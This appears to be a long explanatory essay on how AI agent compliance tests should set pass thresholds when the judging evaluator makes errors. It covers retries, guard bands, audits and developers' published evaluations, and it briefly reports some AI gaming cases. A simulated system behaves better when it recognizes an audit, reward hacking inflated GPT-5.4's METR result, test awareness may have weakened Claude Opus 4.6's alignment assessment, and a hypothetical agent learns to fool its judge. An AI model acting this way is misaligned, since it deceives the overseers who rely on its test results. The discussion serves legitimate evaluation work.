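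The table treats windows as separate, but the rule is applied after every action to the most recent 100, so consecutive windows share 99 actions. This overlap doesn't change agent A's share of failing windows, which stays at 3.4%, but it makes those windows occur in runs, because a cluster of marked failures can stay within the window for up to 100 actions.

Over 1,000 actions, agent A would have a 29% chance of at least one suspension if it were checked in ten separate windows. The rolling rule checks 901 overlapping windows and raises that chance to about 65%, because it also catches clusters that straddle the boundary between two separate windows. If the 901 windows were independent, a suspension would be virtually certain. With 86 required, the chance under the rolling rule drops to about 4%.

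A longer window separates the agents better. If the airline requires 860 marked successes in the last 1,000 actions, a single window suspends agent B about 4% of the time and the agent at 88% about 94% of the time. But the longer window reacts more slowly. If agent A broke and began to comply only half the time, the 100-action rule would suspend it after about 20 more actions, and the 1,000-action rule after about 190. An operator could run both rules, using the short window to catch sudden collapses and the long one to catch small shortfalls.

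*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents while they run, treats the two kinds of mistake as unequal. A person can review a wrongly blocked operation and allow it, but nobody can recall leaked data or a settled fraudulent payment. That is a good reason to accept some false suspensions, but a weaker reason to accept a rule that suspends agent B in 69% of windows, since reviewers would spend much of their time reinstating a good agent and might start to do so automatically.

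### Retries

The agent at 88% has a 6.7% chance of passing one 100-trial test that requires 90 marked successes. If the developer can resubmit it unchanged after each failure, it has a 29% chance of passing at least one of five tests and about a 50% chance of passing at least one of ten. With 86 required, the chance is 37% for one test and 90% for five. Lowering the requirement to correct for a strict judge therefore makes unlimited retries more dangerous, because the judge's strictness had reduced the bad agent's chance of passing each test.

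One remedy is to make each attempt harder. If the airline requires 92 marked successes, an agent exactly at the bar has a 4.9% chance of passing one test but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. Requiring 94 lowers the five-test figure to 4.8%. Agent A then passes only 62% of individual tests but still has a 99% chance of passing at least one of five, compared with 15% for Agent B.

The other remedy is to pool the results, so that a new attempt adds to the old record instead of replacing it. With a corrected bar of 430 marked successes in 500 trials, the agent at 88% passes about 15% of the time and agent B about 90%. An uncorrected bar of 450 nearly eliminates wrong passes but leaves agent B with a 7% chance of passing. Pooling also needs a rule about what counts as a new agent, since a developer could otherwise erase a bad record by changing a line of the prompt.

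### Stopping when the score looks good

A developer who watches the running score and stops testing at a favorable moment is also retrying. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, offer a certificate that stays valid however often the developer looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent's measured pass rate is at or below the bar. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and after each trial multiplies it by

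1 + λ(y − t′),

where y is 1 for a marked success and 0 for a marked failure, λ is the size of the bet, and t′ is the corrected bar. If the claim is true, the money cannot grow on average. A theorem published by Jean Ville in 1939 then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 units to one in 20, so reaching 20 is enough to certify the agent with a 5% risk.

With a corrected bar of 86% and a bet tuned to agent A, each marked success multiplies the money by 1.094 and each marked failure by 0.42. Agent A reaches 20 units after about 90 trials on average. Agent B tends to lose money on the same bet and usually never qualifies. With a smaller bet tuned to it, agent B needs about 2,100 trials. The developer does not know the margin in advance, so Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest splitting the money among several bets. In their experiments, a bad choice of bet made certification up to 28 times slower,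 but the rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.71%.

The certificate concerns marked successes, so using it with a judge requires the corrected bar and good estimates of the judge's error rates. It is also permanent, and the researchers checked that their software kept a certificate in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct because the certificate rejects a claim about the whole series of trials, but an operator still needs a separate rule for suspending an agent that has deteriorated.

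### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Some proposals define what it means for an agent to keep complying. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts a method from software engineering in which each component has written obligations. A contract for an agent has hard constraints, which it must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly if it recovers. The agent satisfies the contract at level (p, δ, k) if two conditions hold over a session:

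- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard constraint at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

The p in this definition is a required probability, so it corresponds to the threshold t used elsewhere in this discussion. It applies to whole sessions, which makes it much stricter than the same number applied to single actions. If agent A takes 20 independent actions in a session and complies with a hard constraint on 99% of actions, it completes only 82% of sessions without a violation. To raise that to 90%, it needs to comply on about 99.5% of actions.

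The definition uses the true state of each constraint and has no term for evaluator error, which accumulates over a session. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of compliant actions would report a violation in 64% of a flawless agent's 20-action sessions. For the agent to pass 90% of these sessions, the false-fail rate per action has to be below about 0.5%.

Soft constraints tolerate more evaluator error. With a recovery window of two steps, one false fail does no harm unless the judge makes the same mistake on the next two steps. If the mistakes are independent and occur 5% of the time, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 8,000. If the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, as Im's did, the window gives little protection. A lenient judge causes the opposite problem, because a few false passes can make one long lapse look like several short ones with quick recoveries.

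Bhardwaj reports that agents with contracts met between 88% and 100% of their hard constraints in tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions. These figures depend on the accuracy of the checks. The second paper describes an earlier version of the software in which a check for leaked personal data worked during enforcement but silently returned "false" during measurement, because two parts of the program stored the data differently. The same contract therefore had two compliance rates. The current version labels an action "unevaluated" when a check cannot run and leaves it out of the rate, but wrong verdicts still count.

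*Governing What You Cannot Observe* objects to contracts whose recovery step loosens the threshold after a violation, because an attacker could keep provoking violations until the threshold was as loose as they needed. The objection is sound but does not apply to the published definition, in which recovery means corrective action by the agent. It would apply to an airline that responded to frequent suspensions by lowering the required score without checking whether the judge's errors had caused them.

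### Pass, fail and inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool with three possible verdicts. The tool computes a confidence interval for the agent's pass rate using Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the tester needs more trials. For example, if the threshold is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200.

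The third verdict would help agents near the threshold, because a short test would not have to pass or fail them on too little evidence. However, it accounts only for uncertainty due to chance. With a 90% threshold and the judge with 5% errors, if the agents score exactly their averages, agent A passes after about 210 trials. Agent B stays inconclusive until about 710 trials and then fails, although its true rate is above the threshold.

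Bhardwaj acknowledges that a language-model judge adds randomness, and treats the agent and the judge as a single random process. The verdict therefore applies to the measured pass rate q, which the tool does not convert back to the true rate. The paper's limitations section gives the pass rate as the probability that the agent is correct times the probability that the evaluator is, which leaves out false passes. For agent C, which complies 85% of the time, and the lenient judge that passes half of its violations, this product would be about 83%, but the measured pass rate is 90.8%. The paper recommends rule-based evaluators where possible and averaging several runs of a judge otherwise, but averaging does not remove mistakes that the judge repeats.

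The tool can also stop a test early once the evidence is strong, which reduced the average test from 100 trials to 22 in the paper's experiments. But every model had a 100% pass rate in every scenario, so the saving applies to agents with the widest possible margin.

AgentAssay also links a pass to satisfying a behavioral contract, but it redefines (p, δ, k). Its k is the number of consecutive observations over which the success rate must exceed p. An agent could meet that condition while breaking a hard constraint in many sessions, which the original definition would not allow.

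### How noise changes a developer's choice of margin

So far the agent's true rate has been fixed, but a developer can pay to raise it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this choice for AI agents that operate a user's account on an online platform, where the developer invests to lower the agent's risk. A certified agent gets protected access, while the platform may exclude an uncertified one. In the version without noise, a developer for whom the standard is demanding invests just enough to meet it, because lowering risk further costs money and earns no more access.

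When evaluation is noisy, the certifier sees the agent's true risk plus a random error. If certification requires the agent to meet the risk limit with 95% probability, its true risk must be far enough below the limit to cover 95% of the errors. This requirement makes the effective standard stricter, so the developer has to choose a safety margin and do the extra work to achieve it.

Under the airline's rules, an agent needs a true rate of about 95%, a margin of five points, to have a 95% chance of passing one 100-action window that requires 86 marked successes. With the 1,000-action window it needs only about 91.8%, so better measurement lowers the compliance rate the developer must reach by more than three points.

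A little noise encourages a wider margin, but a lot of it makes effort nearly worthless. In Zhang and Xu's model, the benefit of a small improvement depends on how likely the random error is to be almost exactly as large as the agent's distance from the bar. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the agent is two points above the bar. One more point of compliance then raises its chance of passing at these rates:

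| Typical size of the error (standard deviation) | Increase in the chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.03 points |
| 2 points | 12 points |
| 10 points | 4 points |

The agent is already safe when the evaluator's errors are very small, and its result is mostly luck when they are very large. A judge with a low J further weakens the developer's incentive to improve the agent, and under Im's lenient judge almost no incentive would remain. A constant bias instead shifts the effective threshold, so developers who know about the bias aim for the wrong threshold.

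Zhang and Xu recommend monitoring, liability and suspension rules for unsafe agents that get certified, and appeals and recertification for good agents that don't. These safeguards can conflict, because recertification also gives weak agents another chance to pass by luck. An appeal avoids this if it examines the disputed marks or adds new trials to the old ones.

### Where to put the bar

The position of the threshold also affects incentives. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, studies a platform that shows new creators' work to a limited number of users and promotes creators who reach a set number of successes. Creators choose how much to invest in quality before the test. Part of their return comes from the slope of the pass probability, which is how much a small improvement in quality raises the chance of promotion.

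For a test of n trials that requires s marked successes, that slope is

dP/dp = J · s · C(n, s) · q^(s−1) · (1 − q)^(n−s).

(Nguyen's version has no evaluator error, which here adds the factor J and replaces the true rate with q.) For the airline's 100-trial test with 90 required and 5% errors, the formula gives:

| True compliance rate | Chance of passing | Gain per extra point of compliance |
|---|---|---|
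| 80% | 0.07% | 0.05 points |
| 88% | 7% | 3.1 points |
| 92% | 31% | 9.6 points |
| 95% | 65% | 11.6 points |
| 99% | 97% | 3.2 points |

The incentive to improve compliance is strongest near the effective bar of about 94% and very weak for an agent far below it. Raising the bar can therefore backfire, as Nguyen warns. If an agent complies 88% of the time, one more percentage point of compliance raises its pass probability by 9.3 points when the requirement is 86 marked successes, but by only 0.06 points when the requirement is 95. In the second case, the developer may give up trying to improve the agent.

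Nguyen's main remedy is to guarantee creators some early exposure whatever their test result, so that even those who fail benefit from higher quality, and to add a one-time payment for passing. A small supervised deployment might play a similar role for AI agents where failures do little harm. Where failures are dangerous, the threshold is partly meant to discourage weak entrants, so it matters less that agents far below it have little incentive to improve.

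### Audits that accuse honest developers

Some developers may spend money on looking compliant instead of on complying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants, such as borrowers, who can fake the features that a decision rule rewards. The deciding firm can audit applicants, but the more it audits, the more honest applicants it falsely accuses.

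Suppose acceptance is worth 1 unit to an applicant, faking costs 0.2, and being caught leaves the applicant 5 units worse off than being accepted. Undetected faking then gains 0.8, so an audit that catches 16% of fakers removes the profit (0.16 × 5 = 0.8). If honest applicants are a quarter as likely as fakers to be accused, this audit wrongly accuses 4% of them. Raising the catch rate to 80% deters no additional fakers but wrongly accuses 20% of honest applicants, which reduces their expected gain from applying to zero. At higher rates, they withdraw. Under the model's assumptions, the best level of auditing is therefore the lowest one that deters faking.

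Fakers respond only to the catch rate multiplied by the penalty, so rare audits with harsh penalties deter them as well as frequent audits with mild ones, but the two policies affect the wrongly accused very differently. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty allowed and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. By the same reasoning, a regulator with an error-prone judge should be wary of making a single failed check ruinous, particularly for agents with small margins.

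The model assumes that everyone knows the audit policy and that the penalty for being caught is certain. It also assumes that all honest applicants face the same risk of false accusation. In the airline example, that risk depends heavily on the margin, so honest developers near the threshold would be the first to withdraw.

### Gaming continuous monitoring

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports a performance figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. They take the six-month reporting cycle from the European Union's Digital Services Act. In each audited round, the auditor compares the report with the true figure and flags any gap larger than sampling error would normally produce.

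The simulated company can report old figures, add a constant five points, or choose the best of several estimates. It can also cut its sample when results are poor, or report honestly only in rounds it knows the auditor will check. The auditor's five policies are a single audit, an audit every third round, four randomly chosen rounds, regular audits with a minimum sample size, and regular audits that become more frequent after a suspicious gap.

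The first regular audit catches a constant five-point exaggeration. If the company cuts its sample from 1,000 to 100, the same exaggeration goes undetected under every policy except the one that sets a minimum sample size, because the allowance for chance at a rate of 50% grows from 3.1 points to 9.8. A company that knows the audit dates avoids detection under every policy. When the auditor chooses dates at random and keeps them secret, the audits catch two simple strategies the company might use instead in all 30 simulated runs.

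Audits also flag honest companies. In 200 runs with honest reports based on samples of 1,000, each audit raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. Over four audits, between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest companies received at least one. Raising the standard of evidence to account for the number of audits reduced this to 6.5% or less, but it also slowed detection. Under regular audits, the company that picks its best estimate was detected in round 4.2 on average instead of round 2.7.

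These false-alarm rates assume that the auditor knows the true figure exactly, and Burnat and Davidson leave the auditor's measurement errors for later work. Such errors could matter more than chance. Suppose agent B's developer honestly reports a compliance rate of about 92% from 1,000 trials, and the auditor measures 87.8% using a judge that misjudges 5% of trials. The allowance for chance is only about 1.7 points, so the auditor would wrongly accuse the developer almost every time.

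The benchmark's default settings would hide this problem because they start the true figure at 50%, where the mistakes of a judge with equal error rates would nearly cancel. The benchmark also has no payoffs and does not estimate how often real companies behave in these ways. It can show which audit rules a given strategy defeats, but not which strategies a developer close to the bar would choose.

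## Setting thresholds for AI safety evaluations

A developer whose agent scores just below the pass threshold has a strong incentive to dispute the rules, so the tester should set them before anyone sees a score, including what to do if the result is too close to call.

### A procedure for setting the bar

A tester who knows that the evaluator makes mistakes can proceed in six steps:

1. Choose t, the true compliance rate the system must reach, and the largest acceptable risk of passing a system exactly at that rate.
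2. Choose a higher rate at which a system should almost always pass.
3. Measure a and b against trusted labels, on trials like those in the test.
4. Convert the bar into the average score of a system exactly at t, which is b + Jt.
5. Choose the number of trials, allowing for the uncertainty in a and b.
6. Set a pass mark above the converted bar and a fail mark below it. A score between the two leads to more testing.

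The airline requires 90% compliance and accepts a 5% risk of passing an agent exactly at that rate. It also wants an agent with 96% compliance to have at least a 95% chance of passing.

People then label 260 compliant conversations and 40 violations. Some of the violations are planted, because a good agent produces few. The judge wrongly fails 13 of the compliant conversations and wrongly passes 4 of the violations, so a is 5%, b is 10% and J is 0.85. The converted bar is 86.5%.

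An agent at 96% scores 91.6% on average, which is 5.1 points above the converted bar. That gap must cover 1.645 standard errors to guard against passing an agent at 90% and another 1.645 to guard against failing one at 96%, so the standard error can be at most 1.55 points. The 300 labels contribute 1.31 points. Because independent uncertainties add as squares, that leaves about 0.84 points for random variation in the judge's score, which requires about 1,700 trials. With fewer than about 210 labels in the same proportions, no number of trials would be enough.

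The airline runs 2,000 trials, which gives a standard error of 1.51 points, a pass mark of 89.0% and a fail mark of 84.0%. By the normal approximation, agents then get these results:

| True compliance rate | Pass | More testing | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (agent A) | Nearly 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 96% | 96% | 4% | Almost 0 |
| 92% (agent B) | 30% | 70% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
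| 85% (agent C) | Almost 0 | 13% | 87% |

With the same judge and an uncorrected 90% bar, agent B almost always failed. Now it usually goes on to a second stage, which gives it another chance to pass by luck, so the 5% risk has to be split between the two stages. At 2.5% each, the first stage's pass mark rises to about 89.5%. In the second stage, agent B would need roughly 2,000 new human labels and 10,000 trials for an 80% chance of passing. The airline might reasonably ask the developer to improve the agent instead.

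Anthropic has proposed that third parties test AI systems in two stages. The first is a fast automated test that covers a wide area and errs on the side of raising alarms. If it finds potential problems, a more thorough test follows, probably led by human experts. Under this proposal, a system that raises no alarm skips the second stage, so the first stage needs a low false-pass rate. The airline's procedure also sends agents to the second stage when the evidence in their favor is only weak.

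### Guard bands

Engineers also have to decide whether a machined part meets its specification when the measurement is uncertain. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines a guard band as the distance between the specified limit and the limit the inspector applies. Its width is usually a multiple of the measurement's standard uncertainty. With a band of two standard uncertainties, a part whose true value is exactly at the specified limit has about a 2.3% chance of being accepted, and with a band of 1.645 the chance is 5%.

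The airline's pass mark already includes such a band. It is 2.5 points wide on the judge's scale, or 2.9 points of true compliance after dividing by J, so an agent needs a corrected score of 92.9% to pass. Halving the uncertainty would make the band half as wide.

The inspector can also apply no band, or put the band on the other side of the limit so that only clear evidence of a defect leads to rejection. JCGM 106 calls these choices simple acceptance and guarded rejection. With the airline's 2,000 trials and 300 labels, the chances of passing are:

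| Rule | Corrected score needed | Agent at 88% (should fail) | Agent at 90% | Agent B (92%) | Agent at 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 92.9% | 0.3% | 5% | 30% | 96% |
| Simple acceptance | 90% | 13% | 50% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Guarded rejection | 87.1% | 70% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The measurement is equally good in every row. Guarded acceptance protects the airline's customers but disadvantages developers like agent B's, and guarded rejection does the reverse.

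ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, requires whoever is trying to prove something about a part to allow for measurement uncertainty. A supplier proving that a part conforms must measure it inside the limit by the width of the band, and a customer proving that it does not must measure it outside by the same width. In the airline example, a developer seeking approval would need a corrected score of at least 92.9%, while a regulator seeking to withdraw an approved agent would need one below 87.1%. Neither side can prove its case with a score between those figures, which is the same range that leads to more testing.

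Metrologists correct for known errors first and use the guard band only for the uncertainty that remains. Raising the threshold without correcting for those errors is a poor substitute. With the airline's judge, raising it from 90% to 92% increases the true rate needed to pass from 94.1% to 96.5%, when it was already above the intended 90%. With the lenient judge that passed half of all violations, the same change increases the true rate needed from about 83% to 87.5%, which is still too low.

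The guard band should also cover uncertainty that the calibration data cannot resolve. Suppose the judge's false-fail rate on a new agent could differ from the measured rate, with a standard deviation of two points. The guard band then grows from 2.9 to 4.6 points. Agent A still passes about 95% of the time, but the agent at 96% passes only about 70%. Labels on the new agent would remove this uncertainty, which more labels on old agents would not reduce.

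### Bars in use

*AILuminate* grades a chatbot by the share of its responses that violate the benchmark's rules. The top grade, Excellent, requires a share below 0.1%, which no system had reached when the benchmark came out. The other grades depend on the system's share divided by that of a reference system:

| Grade | Ratio to the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 0.5 or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
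| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. As such models improve, the reference should too, so a chatbot's grade could drop even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

MLCommons chose its evaluator to minimize false passes and accepted many false fails. It argues that this hardly distorts the grades because the reference system's score has the same bias. But a bias added to both scores does not cancel when one is divided by the other. With the airline's judge, the measured share of violations is 5% plus 0.85 times the true share. If the reference system's true share is 4%, its measured share is 8.4%. A flawless chatbot would have a measured share of 5%, a ratio of 0.60, and get only a Good. A chatbot three times as bad as the reference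 would have a ratio of 1.8 and get a Fair instead of a Poor. Subtracting the false-fail rate from both measured shares before dividing would restore the true ratios.

The effect of moving a cut-off is clear from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, a set of 77 tasks such as planning a trip or comparing products. A language-model judge scores the parts of each result, and a run passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part is seriously deficient. Across 19 combinations of model and software, the share of runs that passed was:

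| Cut-off for each run's score | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% |
| 80% | 44.1% |
| 85% | 31.7% |
| 90% | 18.4% |
| 95% | 7.4% |

This cut-off applies to the score of a single run, not to a system's pass rate, but it strongly affects how many systems qualify. If a buyer wanted at least half of the tasks to pass, 11 of the 19 combinations would qualify with a 75% cut-off, two with 85% and none with 95%. The ranking changed much less, so the exact cut-off matters much less for choosing the best system than for deciding whether a system is adequate.

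About one run in eight scored between 80% and 85%, so a judge that scored five points too low would wrongly fail that many runs. Scores can shift by more than this. When Huang and colleagues had the same outputs judged again after 30 days, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because the web pages the agents cited had changed.

A threshold can also be so strict that a perfect candidate fails it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated a credit-screening system that had to adapt to a new rule. A gate approved a change only if it clearly reduced errors and broke no more than 0.5% of the cases the system had been getting right. The simulation also flipped 2% of outcomes at random to represent execution errors.

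In the hardest setting, the gate rejected the exactly correct change 24 times, and only five of ten runs recovered. All ten recovered with a tolerance of 1%. The rejections occurred because the correct change altered the answer in about a fifth of cases, and random flips from the 2% noise made some of those look like new mistakes. The published error rates imply that a perfect change would appear to break about 0.54% of the previously correct cases, just over the limit.

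Akhtyamov suggests scaling the tolerance to the noise expected in the cases a change affects. A guard band based on measured uncertainty follows the same principle. The simulation does not show that 1% is safe, because no harmful change got through at either setting.

### A proposal for conformance claims

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes that regulators require a claim about a failure rate instead of a benchmark score. The developer would freeze the system's configuration and declare the mix of situations it will face. The claim would also state a failure limit, a confidence level, an expiry date and a fallback, such as human staff, for when monitoring raises an alarm. deVadoss argues that the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act lacks such details, since it does not say how confident anyone should be in a certificate or how long it holds.

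In the main example, the maximum acceptable failure rate is 5%, so the required success rate is 95%, and the risk of wrongly passing a system is at most 2.5%. A system passes if it fails no more than 11 of 400 trials, which is an observed success rate of at least 97.25%. The 2.25 points above the requirement are a guard band against passing by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 89% of the time.

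The calculation assumes a perfect grader, as deVadoss acknowledges. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of compliant trials, the system's chance of passing falls from 89% to about 47%. If it wrongly fails 5%, even a flawless system passes only about 2% of the time. A regulator who adopted the rule would first have to convert the limit to account for grader error.

The proposal's main strength is its attention to how a developer might exploit a test. These results all come from simulations or exact calculations, and no real AI system took part:

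- *A favorable mix.* Developers who could declare an easier mix of situations than the real one got unacceptable systems certified 46% of the time. A sufficiently large penalty for misreporting the mix reduced this to 0.2%.
- *Recognizing the audit.* A system with a true failure rate of 6% passed 74% of the time if it always recognized audits and then failed 60% less often. If it could not recognize them, it passed 0.2% of the time.
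- *A neglected group.* If 1% of users experienced a failure rate of 15% and everyone else 2%, the system passed 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for that small group would take about 31,200 trials in total.

To keep a system from recognizing a test, deVadoss suggests that the auditor choose a random sample of real deployment traffic in advance, lock in the choice with a cryptographic commitment, and judge the outcomes only afterwards. The system then cannot identify which of its actions will be judged. This would remove the effect of test awareness, which no fixed guard band can cover, but some failures would affect real users before the auditor sees them.

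### The case against raising bars

A tester can guard against evaluator error by raising the threshold until no bad system can pass. The most obvious drawback is that good systems then fail, and something else has to do their work. deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate rose to 20% halfway through a stream of 2,000 tasks. Switching to a fallback that failed 1% of the time cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But when each task done by the fallback added a loss equal to a fifth of a failure, switching raised total losses from 220 to 229.

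Suppose the airline's own staff break the cancellation policy in 3% of conversations. Rejecting agent B, which breaks it in 8%, prevents five violations per 100 conversations. Rejection is worthwhile only if the extra cost of having staff handle a conversation is less than a twentieth of the harm from a violation. An incident report that counts only the agent's failures would make rejection look right however much the staff cost.

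A higher threshold also increases the incentive to exploit the judge's errors. If agent C learned to write violations that the airline's judge always accepts, it would score 95.8%, although its true compliance rate is 85%. A flawless agent scores only 95% under the same judge, so any threshold that excludes agent C would also exclude the flawless agent.

Akhtyamov's simulation shows how optimization can exploit a gap in measurement without any intention to cheat. Reviewers saw every case that the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they could easily spot false alarms but not missed cases. Without a gate that tested each change on fully labeled cases, the program kept changes that reduced the visible errors. In one group of runs, it brought false alarms down to the ideal 2% but missed 80% of the cases it should have flagged. A stricter limit on visible errors would have pushed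 it further toward missing cases. The gate prevented this because complete labels exposed the missed cases.

Another defense is to keep the evaluator's models secret. MLCommons does this because a developer could otherwise use the models as a filter and get a perfect score with an unsafe system. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's error rates.

These objections still allow a high bar where a single wrong pass could do great harm, but they suggest that testers should base the bar on that harm and the measured uncertainty, and check separately for exploited weaknesses in the judge.

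### Improving the system, the evaluator or the test

A developer with a limited budget can improve the system, improve the evaluator or run more trials. Paying for human labels is a fourth option, since they make the evaluator's error rates more certain without changing them. Starting from the airline's test, with its 5% risk in a single stage, each change has this effect on the chance of passing:

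| Change | Agent B (92%) | Agent at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 89% |
| One more point of true compliance | 52% | 96% |
| Half the judge's error rates | 47% | 99% |
| Three times as many human labels | 47% | 99% |
| Ten times as many trials | 36% | 94% |

More trials help least because about three quarters of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the human labels. More trials would be worthwhile if the error rates were already well known or if the first test had been short.

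For agent B, improving the system helps most, because one point increases its margin by half. For the agent at 95%, a better judge or more labels help more, because a point adds only a fifth to the margin. Agent A already passes nearly every time, so its developer would do better to check whether the trials resemble real use. An agent below the bar should not pass, so the only legitimate option is to improve it. Near 100%, where one false fail can cause a flawless agent to miss the bar, the money is better spent on trials, human review of flagged failures and measuring the evaluator's catch rate.

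The choice also depends on what each improvement costs. In *EverydayBench*, raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its pass rate from 30% to 45% and multiplied the cost per task by five. One step within that range, from high to extra-high effort, raised the cost by 22% but lowered the pass rate from 39% to 36%. Because spending more doesn't always raise the pass rate, a developer should measure the gain from a change before paying for it.

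Improving an evaluator can take fairly little effort. Huang and colleagues planted 472 faults in agents' work, such as a wrong price or a citation to the wrong page. A judge with a single general prompt caught 81% of them. The full evaluator, which used separate criteria for each task and checked the cited pages, caught 91%, so it missed about half as many. It also raised false alarms on 11.7% of 120 unaltered items. If that rate applied to whole trials, a flawless agent would score 88.3% on average, below a 90% threshold that hadn't been corrected for evaluator error. For agent B, a developer would gain more by reducing those false alarms than by catching more faults.

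### What developers publish

In its November 2026 recommendations for safety evaluations, Anthropic points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a particular set of tests. This is a relative bar, like most of the AILuminate grades. It needs no fixed threshold, but the judge's error rates have to be similar for both models. A new model can also beat a poor predecessor without being safe enough.

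OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report the claim being tested, the exact system, its budget, and the tools and instructions it had. They should also describe how they checked for problems such as broken tasks, refusals and reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. The recommended items do not include a pass threshold, the evaluator's error rates or the system's margin.

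In one of OpenAI's examples, false passes roughly doubled a model's result. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about six hours when METR discounted the successes that human reviewers had traced to reward hacking. GPT-5.4 would therefore have exceeded any threshold between six and 13 hours before the review and fallen below it afterwards.

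Suppose a developer announced that it had shelved a model for doing poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. An outsider would need the threshold, the score and the evaluator's error rates to tell whether the model failed clearly or narrowly missed under a strict evaluator. OpenAI's playbook leaves alignment tests for later work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". Nobody can calculate a margin from such claims. Words may still be less misleading than a number here, because the claims combine several kinds of evidence about events too rare to count in a test, and a precise threshold would suggest a measurement that nobody had made.

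Evaluator error also matters for verbal claims. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In pass/fail terms, the assessment's false-pass rate was above zero, but its size was unknown.

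Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also leaves room for judgment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi argues that version 3.0 rests on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that it depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic put three more versions into effect between late April and early July 2026. Revising a policy as knowledge improves is sensible, but a threshold limits a developer only if it stays fixed from the start of a test until the decision.

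Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything itself because some details are commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Publishing evaluator error rates and the distance between a score and the pass threshold would probably reveal few such details.
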